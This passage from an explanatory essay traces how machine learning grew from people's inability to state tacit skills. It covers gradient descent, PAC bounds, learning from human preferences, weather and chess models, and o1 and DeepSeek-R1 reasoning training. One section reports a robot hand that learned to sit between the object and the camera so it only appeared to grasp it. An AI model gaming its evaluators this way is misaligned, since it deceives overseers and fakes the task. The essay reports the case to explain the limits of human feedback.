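and the output becomes 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.5. One step has halved the error. The next brings the output to 1.75, and further steps bring it as close to 2 as anyone wants. A step can also be too big. With a step size of 0.5, the output would jump to 3.5, which is further from 2 than it was at the start.

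The computer calculated which way to move each weight here. It didn't try out different weights, although people often call training trial and error. Calculating the direction saves a lot of work in a larger program, such as the digit recogniser. Testing its parameters one at a time would mean running the program more than 100,000 times for every picture. The usual method works backwards from the output and finds all the slopes with about as much work as a few runs. If the computer instead changed all the parameters at random, about half of the changes would make the program worse, and a typical change would affect the loss only about one three-hundredth as much as a change of the same size in the calculated direction.

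The calculation also helps to explain why nobody can state the result. The two weights in the example end near 0.4 and 0.8. Starting them at 0.5 and 0.25 would have given the same first output, but they would have ended near 0.7 and 0.65, which also give an output of 2. The final weights depend partly on their starting values, and neither pair stands for an idea that anyone had in mind. More examples would narrow the choice, but many different settings of a large network can fit the same examples. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) say a typical system has hundreds of millions of weights. The leading language models have more than a trillion, according to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*.

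Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, expected the teacher of a learning machine to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". He thought this made it strange to say, as Lovelace had, that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do. Lovelace's condition still holds for the training procedure, since somebody wrote every step of it, but not for the skill that the procedure produces.

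### Trial, error and reward

Some training is trial and error. Turing gave the example of looking for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. If you try 64, the digits add up to 10, and 10 squared is 100, so 64 is wrong, but you don't learn which number to try next. You have to keep trying until you reach 81.

In evolutionary search, the computer similarly makes copies of a program with random changes, tests them, keeps the best ones and repeats the process. Turing compared teaching a machine to evolution, but he hoped that an experimenter would be faster, because someone who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change that would help. Gradient descent does roughly what this experimenter would do, but for every weight at once.

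In reinforcement learning, the system tries a series of actions and gets a reward, such as 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing. It then adjusts its parameters to make the actions in the successful attempts more likely. The system can calculate how to make an action more likely, but it has to try actions to find out which ones lead to rewards.

A reward contains very little information. A pass or a fail provides at most one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question, and less if the result was easy to predict. A system that already passes 99% of the time gets an average of 0.08 bits per result. Turing pointed out that if a teacher can communicate only by rewards and punishments, the information that reaches the pupil "does not exceed the total number of rewards and punishments applied". He imagined a child learning the poem *Casabianca* by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess. Picking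 one word out of 1,000 takes about ten yes-or-no answers, so a 250-word poem would take about 2,500 if none of it were predictable, whereas a teacher could provide all of this information by reading the poem aloud once.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured this difference in language models. They put secret numbers in some of the training answers and trained the same small set of added parameters in two ways. Supervised training, which shows the model the right answer, stored 92% of the information in two-digit secrets and 60% in eight-digit ones. Reinforcement learning stored none, because it rewards only answers the model produces itself, and the model rarely or never produced a secret number.

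A few bits can still make a big difference to a system that already has most of a skill. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, 2026) added 13 numbers to a language model with 7.6 billion parameters and trained only those numbers, each of which shifted the model's weights in a fixed direction. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on school maths problems from 76% to 91%, while supervised training of the same number of parameters raised it only to 83%.

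The size of the first gain is uncertain, because the paper also cites an earlier figure of 88% for the untrained model. But the model's average on six maths tests, most of them harder, rose from 40% to 50%. Training all of its parameters raised the average to 55%. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, the same as 26 letters of text. That is far too little to describe how to solve maths problems, so the numbers must mostly have made the model use abilities it already had.

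Rewards also provide little information in larger projects. Thinking Machines counts 5.3 million attempts in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model. At one bit per attempt, the rewards provided about two-thirds of a megabyte of information, less than the size of many phone photographs.

### How many examples are enough

A program can match all its examples and still get the next case wrong, as the number puzzle shows. In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) worked out conditions under which this is unlikely. He counted a program as learned if a machine had acquired it "by any means other than explicit programming". His example of a human skill acquired this way was recognising a table, and he noted that people find it difficult to say what procedure they use for such skills. He thought it would be especially significant if machines could learn them.

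Valiant called a set of rules learnable if some procedure can nearly always find a rule that is nearly always right, in a reasonable number of steps. The procedure has to work no matter which rule in the set is the true one and how common each kind of example is.

A later formula gives the number of examples that are enough. Let |*H*| be the number of rules the program can choose from, *ε* the error rate you are willing to accept, and *δ* the risk you are willing to take of ending up with a worse rule. If the program finds a rule that matches all *m* of its examples, it is enough to have

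*m* ≥ (ln|*H*| + ln(1/*δ*)) / *ε*

where ln is the natural logarithm. UW-Madison's *Learning Theory Part 1* credits this result to a 1987 paper by Blumer and others, and the proof is short. A rule with an error rate above *ε* has a probability below 1 − *ε* of matching one random example, and below (1 − *ε*)ᵐ of matching all *m*. That is no more than exp(−*εm*). There are at most |*H*| bad rules, so the probability that any of them matches every example is at most |*H*| × exp(−*εm*). Requiring this to be no more than *δ* and solving for *m* gives the formula.

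The learned soybean rule for purple seed stain is the kind of rule it can cover. It lists three conditions that a plant must meet and ignores the plant's other features. Logicians call such a rule a conjunction. With 20 yes-or-no features, a conjunction can require each feature to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it. This makes 3²⁰ possible rules, or about 3.5 billion. For an error rate of at most 5% and a 1% risk of failure,

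*m* ≥ (20 × ln 3 + ln 100) / 0.05 ≈ 531.5

so 532 examples are enough. A rule that is wrong 5% of the time would match all 532 only about once in 700 billion attempts, so it is unlikely that even one of 3.5 billion such rules would. The number of examples also grows slowly. With 100 features, the number of possible rules has 48 digits, but 2,290 examples are enough.

The formula applies when one of the rules in the set is exactly right, the labels are correct, and each example is an independent random draw. It holds no matter which cases are common, but according to University of Washington lecture notes, the later cases must come from the same source as the examples. The guarantee for a soybean rule learned from wet summers therefore doesn't cover a drought. If none of the rules is exactly right, a similar formula requires 5,316 examples instead of 532, and it guarantees only that the rule's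 error rate will be at most five percentage points higher than it was on the examples.

Programs often need far fewer examples than the formula gives. If each parameter of the digit recogniser takes 32 bits, the formula gives about 45 million pictures for the same 5% and 1% limits, yet people routinely train programs of this kind on 60,000 and get good results. The formula also doesn't cover how long it takes to find a rule that matches the examples, which is sometimes the harder problem.

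Some short programs are probably impossible to learn from examples in any reasonable time. Valiant's evidence came from cryptography. If a machine could learn to imitate a code from examples of coded messages, the code would not be secure, so anyone who believes in secure codes must also believe that some easily computed rules are not learnable. Turing had made a similar point with a small program on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-digit number with another. He defied anyone to study its answers and predict the next one. A person can write out a code's instructions in full, but a machine can't learn them from examples. Recognizing a friend's face is the opposite case, because a machine can learn to do it from examples even though nobody can write out the instructions.

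### Recognising what you can't define

Training is useful for skills that people can't state because they only have to give the right answers for a set of examples, without explaining how they reached them. Norvig just has to put the right names on photographs of his friends, and the American tax officials could have marked the returns that needed an audit.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked even less of people. They wanted to teach machines tasks that people can neither define nor demonstrate but can recognise when done well. One of their examples was scrambling an egg, which is hard to define because a programmer would have to describe the goal in terms of a robot's sensors. In their best-known experiment, they trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, which nobody could have demonstrated with a body like that.

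The robot began by moving at random. From time to time, a person watched two clips of it, each one or two seconds long, and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. A neural network learned from these choices to give each moment of a clip a score. If the scores in one clip add up to *A* and those in the other add up to *B*, the network's prediction that the person will pick the first is

exp(*A*) / (exp(*A*) + exp(*B*))

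Totals of 2 and 1, for example, give the first clip a 73% chance of being picked. Chess ratings turn a difference in points into a chance of winning in much the same way. If the person picks the second clip, gradient descent adjusts the network to raise that clip's total and lower the other's. The robot practised by reinforcement learning, using the network's scores as its reward, while the person went on comparing new clips, mostly ones for which several versions of the scoring network gave different predictions.

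The robot learned to do one backflip after another from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. The comparisons amount to only about 900 bits, or 113 bytes. They only had to teach the network what a good backflip looks like, because the robot worked out the movements in about 70 hours of simulated practice.

The backflip doesn't show that people can't define such a goal. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how the researchers spent two hours writing a reward by hand, a one-line formula based on the robot's backward rotation, height and speed. This also produced a backflip, though they thought it was much less elegant. The researchers made the backflip comparisons themselves, but in most of the other experiments they used contractors who got only a sentence or two of instructions. On a set of standard robot tasks, the method did nearly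 as well with 700 comparisons as training with the official reward. Its results on Atari video games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons.

Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to be consistent about which clip was better than about how many points each deserved. Comparisons also avoid the problem Nisbett and Wilson found with explanations, because training needs only people's choices, not their reasons.

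Researchers later used comparisons for harder movements. In *Preference Transformer* (2023), the same kind of robot learned double backflips from 300 comparisons. To reward a second turn, the scoring network had to account for earlier moments in the jump, and a network that scored each moment separately failed. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) applied the approach to stunt flying.

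Its most important use has been in language models. Shekhar's *What is Deep RL from Human Preferences?* traces the training method behind ChatGPT to the 2017 experiments. Instead of two clips, people compare two replies to the same request, and the model learns to write the kind of reply they prefer. Some developers now leave out the separate scoring network, or have another language model do the comparing. For maths problems with known answers, a simple program can provide the reward. In experiments by Morris and colleagues, an answer had to match the correct one exactly.

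### When people can't recognise it either

A system trained on people's choices learns what looks right to them. In one OpenAI experiment, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers solved that particular problem by adding thick white lines to the picture to help people judge depth.

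Some faults don't show up in a video. The official reward for the simulated robots included a penalty for using too much force at the joints, but Christiano and colleagues removed it from their tests because a person watching a clip can't see force. In the video game Q\*bert, the system never learned to get past the first level from people's comparisons, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing.

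Comparisons can also become out of date. When Christiano and colleagues collected them only at the beginning of training, a system playing the tennis-like game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept up the same rally endlessly. The system had not yet played such rallies when people made the comparisons, so nobody had judged them. People therefore have to keep judging new behaviour throughout training.

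Raters' choices may also depend on things they don't notice, as the shoppers' choice of stockings did. A researcher can deal with the influence of position by showing clips or replies in random order, but other influences are part of the reply itself. If people prefer longer replies without realising it, a model trained on their choices will learn to write longer replies, although nobody asked for that and the raters might deny wanting it.

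The method depends most on people's judgement when mistakes take a long time to appear. Someone comparing two plans for a pension system may have to wait thirty years to find out which was better. Until then, a machine trained on their choice can learn only which plan seemed better to them.

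## Is the lack of explicit knowledge the reason machine learning exists?

When Turing proposed a learning machine in 1950, his reason was that writing the program by hand would take too long. He wanted a program that could pass for a person in a typed conversation, and he guessed that it would need about a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day himself. At that rate, Turing calculated, sixty people might finish in fifty years, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". (They would also have to work every day of the year.)

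He suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind instead and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets, so that the mechanism would be easy to program. Teaching the machine might then take about as much work as teaching a human child.

In his estimate, Turing assumed that the sixty programmers would know what to write. He described ordinary programming as asking a person "how it is done" and translating the answer into instructions, and he didn't suggest that people would be unable to answer. He agreed that nobody can write rules for what a person should do in every situation, such as when a red and a green traffic light come on together. But he brought this up to answer people who thought it proved humans aren't machines, and he never gave it as a reason for machines to learn.

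Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer, also wanted to save labour. In *Machine Learning Explained*, Brooks credits Samuel's 1959 paper on checkers (draughts) with the first use of the phrase "machine learning". In that paper, Samuel complained that programmers had to specify every method "in minute and exact detail", which was slow and expensive. He had been improving his own checkers program by hand since 1952 and wondered whether the computer could do this for him.

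Samuel's program looked a few moves ahead and scored each position by adding up weighted measures, such as which side had more pieces. Samuel supplied a list of possible measures, and the computer found the weights by playing. After eight to ten hours of play, it could beat him. He hadn't known the right weights, so a lack of explicit knowledge was part of his problem. But he also refused to give the program standard openings or any other human advice about good play, because he wanted to study learning.

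Donald Michie, who later wrote about the soybean rules, trained a machine to play noughts and crosses, a game for which anyone can write down a perfect strategy. He had no computer, so he used 304 matchboxes, one for each kind of position the machine could face, and filled them with coloured beads that stood for moves. An operator chose each move by picking a bead at random. After a loss he took away the beads he had picked, and after a win he put each one back with three more of the same colour, so good moves gradually became more likely. Michie reported that the machine was winning most games after 220 games, but Brooks and others could not get simulations of it to do as well.

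Machine learning also grew out of statistics, which starts from measurements. In 1805 Adrien-Marie Legendre published the method of least squares, which finds the formula that best fits a set of observations, and used it to calculate the orbits of comets. In 1936 Ronald Fisher looked for the weighted sum of four measurements, such as petal length, that best distinguished one species of iris from another. Neither man was trying to replace an expert's failed explanation, and in Legendre's case there was no human skill to explain.

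Later researchers, including Valiant and Norvig, gave Polanyi's reason for using training, which is that people know more than they can explain. But this doesn't explain why training succeeded when it did, because people were just as bad at describing faces in 1960. In Communications of the ACM, Kambhampati attributes the timing to the Internet, which made labelled pictures, recordings and text plentiful.

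### Forecasting hurricanes

Scientists know the main equations that govern the atmosphere. A conventional forecasting program divides the atmosphere into a grid of boxes and estimates the temperature, pressure, wind and humidity in each one from observations. It then uses the equations to calculate how these values will change over the next few minutes, and repeats the calculation until the forecast extends a week ahead. People also train systems to forecast the weather, which suggests that being unable to state a method isn't the only reason to use training.

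Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *GraphCast*, trained a neural network on 39 years of weather records instead. The network predicts the weather six hours ahead from the current weather and the weather six hours earlier, then repeats this using its own predictions to forecast further ahead. It was more accurate than the leading conventional forecast on about 90% of 1,380 measures. It made a ten-day forecast in less than a minute on one chip, while the conventional program, which used a finer grid, needed about an hour on a supercomputer.

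A more recent Google DeepMind model's three-day hurricane forecasts are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day ones, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). In Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reports that up to September 6 of the 2026 season, the model predicted storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days. It predicted storm strength about as well as they did.

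In October, conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards Louisiana. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reports that DeepMind's model correctly predicted from the start that it would reach the western Florida Panhandle.

The official forecasters use DeepMind's model but did worse than it, partly because they deliberately give up some accuracy to keep their forecast steady. A model's predicted path can swing back and forth every few hours, and officials deciding whether to evacuate a city need a forecast that changes only when there is good reason. Local 10 reports that DeepMind's predictions for Hurricane Lowell jumped around while the official forecast moved steadily towards the right path.

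Learning helps with the weather partly because of the cost of detail. Many clouds are much smaller than a box 28 km across, which is the size GraphCast uses. To shrink the boxes to 1 km, a conventional program would need 28 times as many in each horizontal direction, and it would also have to take time steps about 28 times shorter to keep the calculation stable. That makes

28 × 28 × 28 ≈ 22,000

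times as much work, even without adding more layers of boxes. Programmers therefore use approximate rules for whatever happens inside a box. *NeuralGCM* is a program that replaces these rules with training. As *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023) explains, it solves the known equations for the large movements of air, and a neural network predicts the effects of clouds, rain and other processes that the grid is too coarse to show.

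Speed helps too. Nobody knows the present weather exactly, so forecasters run a model many times from slightly different starting points to see how much the results vary. DeepMind's model is fast enough to produce 1,000 possible futures for each storm, up from 50 a year earlier.

Training also saves labour here, much as Samuel had hoped. Lam and colleagues point out that conventional programs don't improve automatically as past records accumulate. Highly trained people have to find better approximations, which is slow and expensive.

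Several studies have found that learned models fail in weather more extreme than anything in their records, where the equations would still hold. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that most of these studies made an unfair comparison. Suppose tomorrow is equally likely to reach 30 or 40 degrees. A network trained to minimise its average squared error will predict 35, so it will never predict the extreme, even if its estimate of the odds is perfect. A single run of a physics program will produce one of the two temperatures, so it will sometimes get the extreme right.

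Wessel and colleagues instead compared forecasts made up of many possible outcomes, for heat over land in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of record temperatures were higher than every outcome in the leading physics model's set, compared with 9–17% for a DeepMind model. After a simple statistical correction, the physics model missed about as few records as the DeepMind model, but it then predicted records too often.

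Learned models still have weaknesses in predicting extremes. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that a DeepMind model predicted location better than the physics model for about 90% of the 41 storms they compared from 2025, but tended to underestimate the strongest winds.

These results also depended heavily on the equations. The weather records used for training are reconstructions, in which a physics program fills the gaps between observations. Most learned models also need a physics program to estimate the present weather before they can make a forecast. DeepMind's Ferran Alet says in Hunt (2026), in *Ask a Scientist*, that physics models are very good at the past and the present, and that AI improves predictions of the future. So explicit knowledge was available and useful, but running the equations directly was not the best way to use it.

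Scientists can know the equations without understanding the learned model. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) says it is an open question why the model can predict a storm's strength so accurately from such a coarse grid.

### Playing chess and Go

Anyone can state a perfect method for playing chess. Consider every legal move, every possible reply, every reply to that, and so on to the end of the game, and then choose the move with the best result against the best replies. The program would be short. Hsu (2025), in *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*, gives the mathematician Claude Shannon's estimate of how long it would take to run. A player usually has about 30 legal moves, so one move and one reply allow about 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves by each side allows

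1,000⁴⁰ = 10¹²⁰

Shannon estimated that a computer checking a million possible chess games a second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. Samuel's estimate for checkers was smaller but also impractical, at 10²¹ centuries.

Practical programs therefore have to stop early, guess how good each position is, and decide which moves are worth considering. A program that considers all 30 moves at each turn reaches 729 million positions after six turns. If it could pick out the three most promising moves each time, it would reach only 729.

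AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned to make both kinds of guess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes how it was given only the rules and learned by playing against itself, starting with random moves. Within 24 hours it was better than any human at chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), and it also beat a leading program in each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that earlier strong chess and shogi programs had all relied on knowledge specific to the game, while AlphaZero used the same method for all three. It still had to be trained separately for each game, and a network trained for chess can't play Go well.

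Chess programs with hand-written scoring formulas, including Stockfish, were already beating the best players without a grandmaster's sense of which positions are good. This history contradicts, for chess, a defense that could be made of the argument about introspection. Grandmasters often can't say why a position seems good, so a defender could say that this sense, rather than the rules, is the knowledge that matters, and that perhaps programs had to learn because nobody could write it down.

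Lack of explicit knowledge is a more plausible reason for using machine learning in Go, where no hand-written program had come close to the top professionals. But even complete explanations from those professionals might not have produced a program as strong as AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games and far surpassed human play. Some of what it learned was probably not known to anyone, so nobody could have explained it.

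### Where hand-written rules are still better

Suppose that a company pays £20 an hour, and half as much again for each hour after the fortieth. Someone who works 45 hours should get

40 × £20 + 5 × £30 = £950

A programmer can write this rule in a line or two, and it will be right for every employee. A learned system that was right 99.9% of the time would pay ten people in a company of 10,000 the wrong amount every payday. If the company started paying overtime after 38 hours, the programmer would change one number, while the learned system would need new examples, which somebody would have to work out by applying the new rule.

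Turing noted this limit in 1950, when he wrote that learned processes "do not produce a hundred per cent certainty of result". This uncertainty matters less in a conversation than in calculating someone's pay.

Hand-written rules also work well for sorting a list. One method splits the list in half, sorts each half in the same way, and then merges them by repeatedly taking whichever of the two front items should come first. A programmer can prove that this method works for every list, and it sorts a million names with fewer than 20 million comparisons. A system trained on examples of sorted lists would have no such proof and would probably be slower.

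### Polanyi's revenge

Kambhampati worries that people now use training even for jobs like these. In his 2021 article in Communications of the ACM, he accepts that programmers had to turn to learning for tasks such as recognising faces. But he complains that researchers and companies then started to treat all knowledge as if it were tacit, which he calls Polanyi's revenge. He has heard of companies that turn their written procedures into examples so that a system can learn the procedures from them. He compares this to a new employee who refuses to be told how the company works and insists on finding out by watching.

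He also thinks systems trained this way are less safe. For example, surgeons' ink marks next to harmless moles caused errors in an approved system for detecting melanoma, a skin cancer, even though any dermatologist could have told its designers that ink is not a symptom.

One reply is that written procedures are often incomplete. Surgeons leave steps out of their descriptions, and Digital's experts forgot rules until they saw XCON make a mistake. Kambhampati grants that an employee who watched as well as read might notice things the manual doesn't mention. But that is a reason to use both the manual and observation, and he objects only to throwing one of them away.

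The better reply is that someone can know the rules of a problem and still have most of the work of solving it left to do. In his own example, Rubik's Cube, people can memorise a method that solves any cube, but it usually takes many more turns than necessary. Finding a short solution means searching through an enormous number of positions. A learned system can guide that search, as AlphaZero does in chess. The reply only partly succeeds here, because hand-written programs also find short solutions quickly.

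Weather forecasting is a stronger example for the other side. The field has the "explicit theories and hard-won causal knowledge" that Kambhampati wanted researchers to use, yet since 2021 learned models have overtaken the programs that apply those theories directly, which fits Sutton's view. But the learned models depend on records that physics programs helped to make, so their success also supports Kambhampati's view that people should combine explicit and learned knowledge.

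He also mentioned another defence of learning. Human brains are networks that learn, and people eventually developed language and explicit rules, so learned systems might do the same. He replied "Perhaps," but thought they were far from that point. They have since come much closer. A company can now give a language model its written procedures and ask it to follow them, as it would with a new employee, without turning them into examples. The model can do this only because it learned to read from an enormous amount of text.

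### Which jobs computers took

Economists have used Polanyi's dictum to explain how computers changed employment. In 2003 David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that computers mainly replaced people in routine tasks, which follow explicit rules, such as bookkeeping and repetitive factory work. Autor later used what he called Polanyi's paradox to explain which jobs were left. Some, such as management, need judgement or persuasion and tend to be well paid. Others, such as cleaning and caring for people, need flexible movement and attention to the situation, and tend to be badly paid. Many routine jobs had been in the middle of the pay scale, so employment grew at both ends.

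This is good evidence that explicit rules made a task easier to automate when people wrote programs by hand, but it doesn't show that learning is the only alternative when nobody can state the rules. Autor described another, which is to simplify the task. A robot that couldn't find its way through a crowded shop can carry shelves around a warehouse if the owners keep people off the floor and mark out the routes.

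By 2024 Autor thought that AI had reversed the old pattern. Earlier programs followed explicit procedures almost perfectly but could not handle tacit knowledge, while the new systems could learn tacit skills from examples but were less dependable with facts and strict procedures. He hoped they would let more people do work once reserved for highly trained experts. A nurse with the right software might take on some of a doctor's decisions, which could bring back some middle-skill jobs. He presented this as a goal society could choose, rather than as a prediction.

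Autor's paradox is about whether people can state a method. Weather forecasting and chess show that it also matters whether a computer can run the method fast enough and in enough detail. The table sorts some tasks by both questions.

| Task | Can anyone state a method? | Is that method practical to run? | What works well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating pay | Yes | Yes | Hand-written rules |
| Sorting a list | Yes, and prove that it works | Yes | Hand-written rules |
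| Balancing a bicycle | Yes, from physics, though most riders can't | Yes | Hand-written rules |
| Forecasting a hurricane's path | Yes, from the equations of the atmosphere | Only with a coarse grid and approximations | A learned system that uses records and starting conditions from physics programs |
| Playing perfect chess | Yes, by trying every possible game | No | Strong but imperfect play, from a search guided by a learned system |
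| Recognising a friend | No | There is no stated method to run | A learned system |

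## What part do human explanations play in training and instructing language models?

A company that gives its written procedures to a language model is using them roughly as the builders of expert systems hoped to use experts' rules. But the model was also trained on people's explanations.

A language model first learns to predict text. Given the beginning of a web page or a book, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and gradient descent raises the probability of the token that came next in the text. Researchers call a model that has had only this training a base model. Nobody picks out explanations for the model, but its training text contains many, in textbooks, recipes, proofs and forum answers.

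### Learning from worked solutions

In OpenAI's recorded talk *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), the researcher Giambattista Parascandolo recalled asking GPT-3, an early language model, how many kilos of potatoes a shop sold if it sold 29 bags in the morning and 17 in the afternoon, and each bag weighed 7 kilos. GPT-3 answered 46, which is the number of bags. When he asked it to think about the problem first, it wrote that the morning's bags weighed 203 kilos and the afternoon's 119, and gave the right total, 322.

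Researchers call the text that a model writes before its answer a chain of thought. It helps because each new token can depend on the ones already written, so the model could use 203 and 119 instead of producing 322 in one step. But GPT-3 did this unreliably, and asking it to think gave people little control over how it did so.

One way to improve on this was to show models how people solve problems. In 2021, for example, OpenAI had people write roughly 8,500 school maths problems with step-by-step solutions, and trained models on most of them. As with any other text, training makes the model more likely to produce the next token of the person's solution.

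Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* explains why copying solutions has limits. If the person wrote "2 + 2 = 4", the training treats "two and two make four" as no better than "2 + 2 = 5", because neither matches. A lot of effort therefore goes into copying the style. Mistakes also accumulate. A model with a 2% chance of going wrong at each step has only a

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

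chance of getting through 50 steps without a mistake.

People also make mistakes in long calculations, but they often notice and go back. Written solutions seldom show how they do this. The article compares this with a program that a student, Stéphane Ross, trained to play a racing game by copying his driving. Ross nearly always kept the car near the middle of the track, so the program had no examples of how to get back from the edge. Its small errors grew until it drove off the road.

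Like Ross's driving, a textbook solution shows only what worked, even if the author first spent an hour on an approach that failed. Parascandolo said that good examples of a thought process are hard to find because "people don't really write down their inner monologue anywhere". Hardly anyone puts their dead ends in a book, even though the people Newell and Simon recorded could report theirs as they worked.

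### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI's o1, which the company announced in September 2024, writes a long chain of thought before it answers, and OpenAI used reinforcement learning to improve it. The launch post, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reports results on the AIME, a difficult competition for American high-school students. On average, o1 solved 74% of the 2024 problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. (A table at the end of the same post gives GPT-4o only 9%.)

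One published example is a code in which "oyfjdnisdr" stands for "think". The model counted letters, tried anagrams and substitutions, and dropped each idea when it didn't work. It eventually found that each pair of coded letters stands for the letter whose place in the alphabet is the average of theirs. O is the 15th letter and Y is the 25th, so they stand for the 20th, T. The model then used this rule to read a longer message. Ahmed El-Kishky, who presented the example in the talk, said he didn't think he could have solved it himself.

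Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* quotes OpenAI on how its team came to use reinforcement learning to train a model to produce and improve its own chains of thought. The first idea that comes to mind, according to OpenAI, is to have people write out their thought processes and train a model on them. But the researchers found that a model trained by reinforcement learning "can do even better than having humans write chains of thought for it".

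This remark matters to the argument about programming because it suggests that even good accounts of human thinking would not have been the best material for building a reasoning system. But it comes without figures for how many accounts people wrote, how good they were or how much better the other method did.

OpenAI has also kept most details of o1's training secret. *o1 a technical primer* guesses that much of the reward came from problems with answers a computer can check, since o1 improved most in maths and programming and hardly at all in creative writing. The primer quotes Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, as saying the team was still planning how to give o1 abilities such as backtracking when the model developed them on its own. But Understanding AI says OpenAI also created many examples of long reasoning for o1 to learn from, so outsiders can't tell how much each part of the training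 contributed.

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a much fuller account of a similar experiment. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, a paper in Nature, describe how they started with a base model and skipped the usual stage of training on worked solutions. They called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Its training repeated these steps:

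1. The computer picks a question with an answer it can check, such as a maths problem or a programming task with tests. A short template asks the model to write its reasoning first and then its answer, and to mark where each begins and ends. The template contains no advice about how to reason.
2. The model writes 16 attempts. They differ because it chooses each token partly at random.
3. A simple program gives each attempt a reward for a correct answer and another for using the markers properly. It doesn't check the reasoning.
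4. The computer compares each attempt's reward with those of the other attempts at the same question.
5. It adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the better attempts more likely and the tokens in the worse ones less likely.

The comparison in step 4 uses the formula

*A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation

where *r* is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation (a measure of spread) are those of the group. Take a smaller group of eight attempts, all with the markers in place, of which two are correct. If a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct attempt scores

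(1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73

and each wrong one scores

(0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

If only one of the eight attempts were correct, its score would be +2.65, so a rare success affects the model more than a common one. If all eight were right or all eight were wrong, no attempt would be better than the average, and the model would learn nothing from that question.

Every token in an attempt gets the same score. A bad step in a successful attempt therefore becomes more likely along with the good ones, but over many attempts the useful steps appear more often in the successes. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, a 2026 paper, warns that rewarding answers alone doesn't ensure that they depend on the written reasoning. Two safeguards stop the model from changing too fast. One limits how much a single update can gain by making an attempt more or less likely,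 and the other penalises the model for moving away from a recent copy of itself.

DeepSeek ran 10,400 rounds of this, each with 32 questions. R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When the researchers took the most common answer from 16 attempts, the score reached 86.7%, far above the average for human competitors.

The chains of thought also became longer, and R1-Zero increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. At one point in training, it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often. In one example, while solving an equation with one square root inside another, it wrote "Wait, wait" and went back over the algebra from the first line. Interconnects reports similar phrases from another model, Tülu 3, after its developers kept rewarding correct answers for longer than was useful.

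Guo and colleagues left out human examples of reasoning because they suspected that copying people would stop the model from finding other methods, including better ones. A longer version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), adds that the solutions people write often omit reflection and checking. The surgeons' descriptions of operations had similar gaps, but a model can practise millions of times and keep whatever leads to correct answers, so nobody has to notice what was missing.

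### What the examples added

R1-Zero had still learned from human explanations. The base model could solve 15.6% of the AIME problems before it received any rewards. It had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and electronic books, including a lot of maths and code. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that this text contained a significant amount of written reasoning, which allowed the model to produce plausible solutions that could be rewarded. Some of the web pages also contained answers generated by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero may have learned indirectly from those models.

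The experiment therefore shows that people didn't have to write examples of reasoning specially for R1-Zero, but not that a model could learn to reason in words without having read any such examples. AlphaZero could start with random moves because even a random game of chess ends in a result. A language model that started with random tokens would almost never write a correct answer, so it would have almost nothing to learn from.

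R1-Zero's output was also hard to read, and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of a chain of thought. So DeepSeek used examples again when training R1, the version it intended people to use. The researchers collected several thousand of R1-Zero's successful chains of thought, and people rewrote some of them in a more natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote others, using these as a guide, and people checked the results.

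These examples seem to have helped R1 mainly with communicating and following instructions, and much less with solving maths problems. On a test of following instructions, R1-Zero scored 46.6%, an early version of R1 trained on the examples scored 71.7%, and the finished R1 scored 83.3%. On the AIME, the early version scored only 59.0%, compared with R1-Zero's 77.9%. DeepSeek attributes this to the small number of examples. More reinforcement learning raised the score to 74.0%, and the finished R1 reached 79.8%.

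Examples mattered more in practical programming. When DeepSeek added a large amount of general text and examples of software work, the score on one code-editing test rose from 25.6% to 44.8%.

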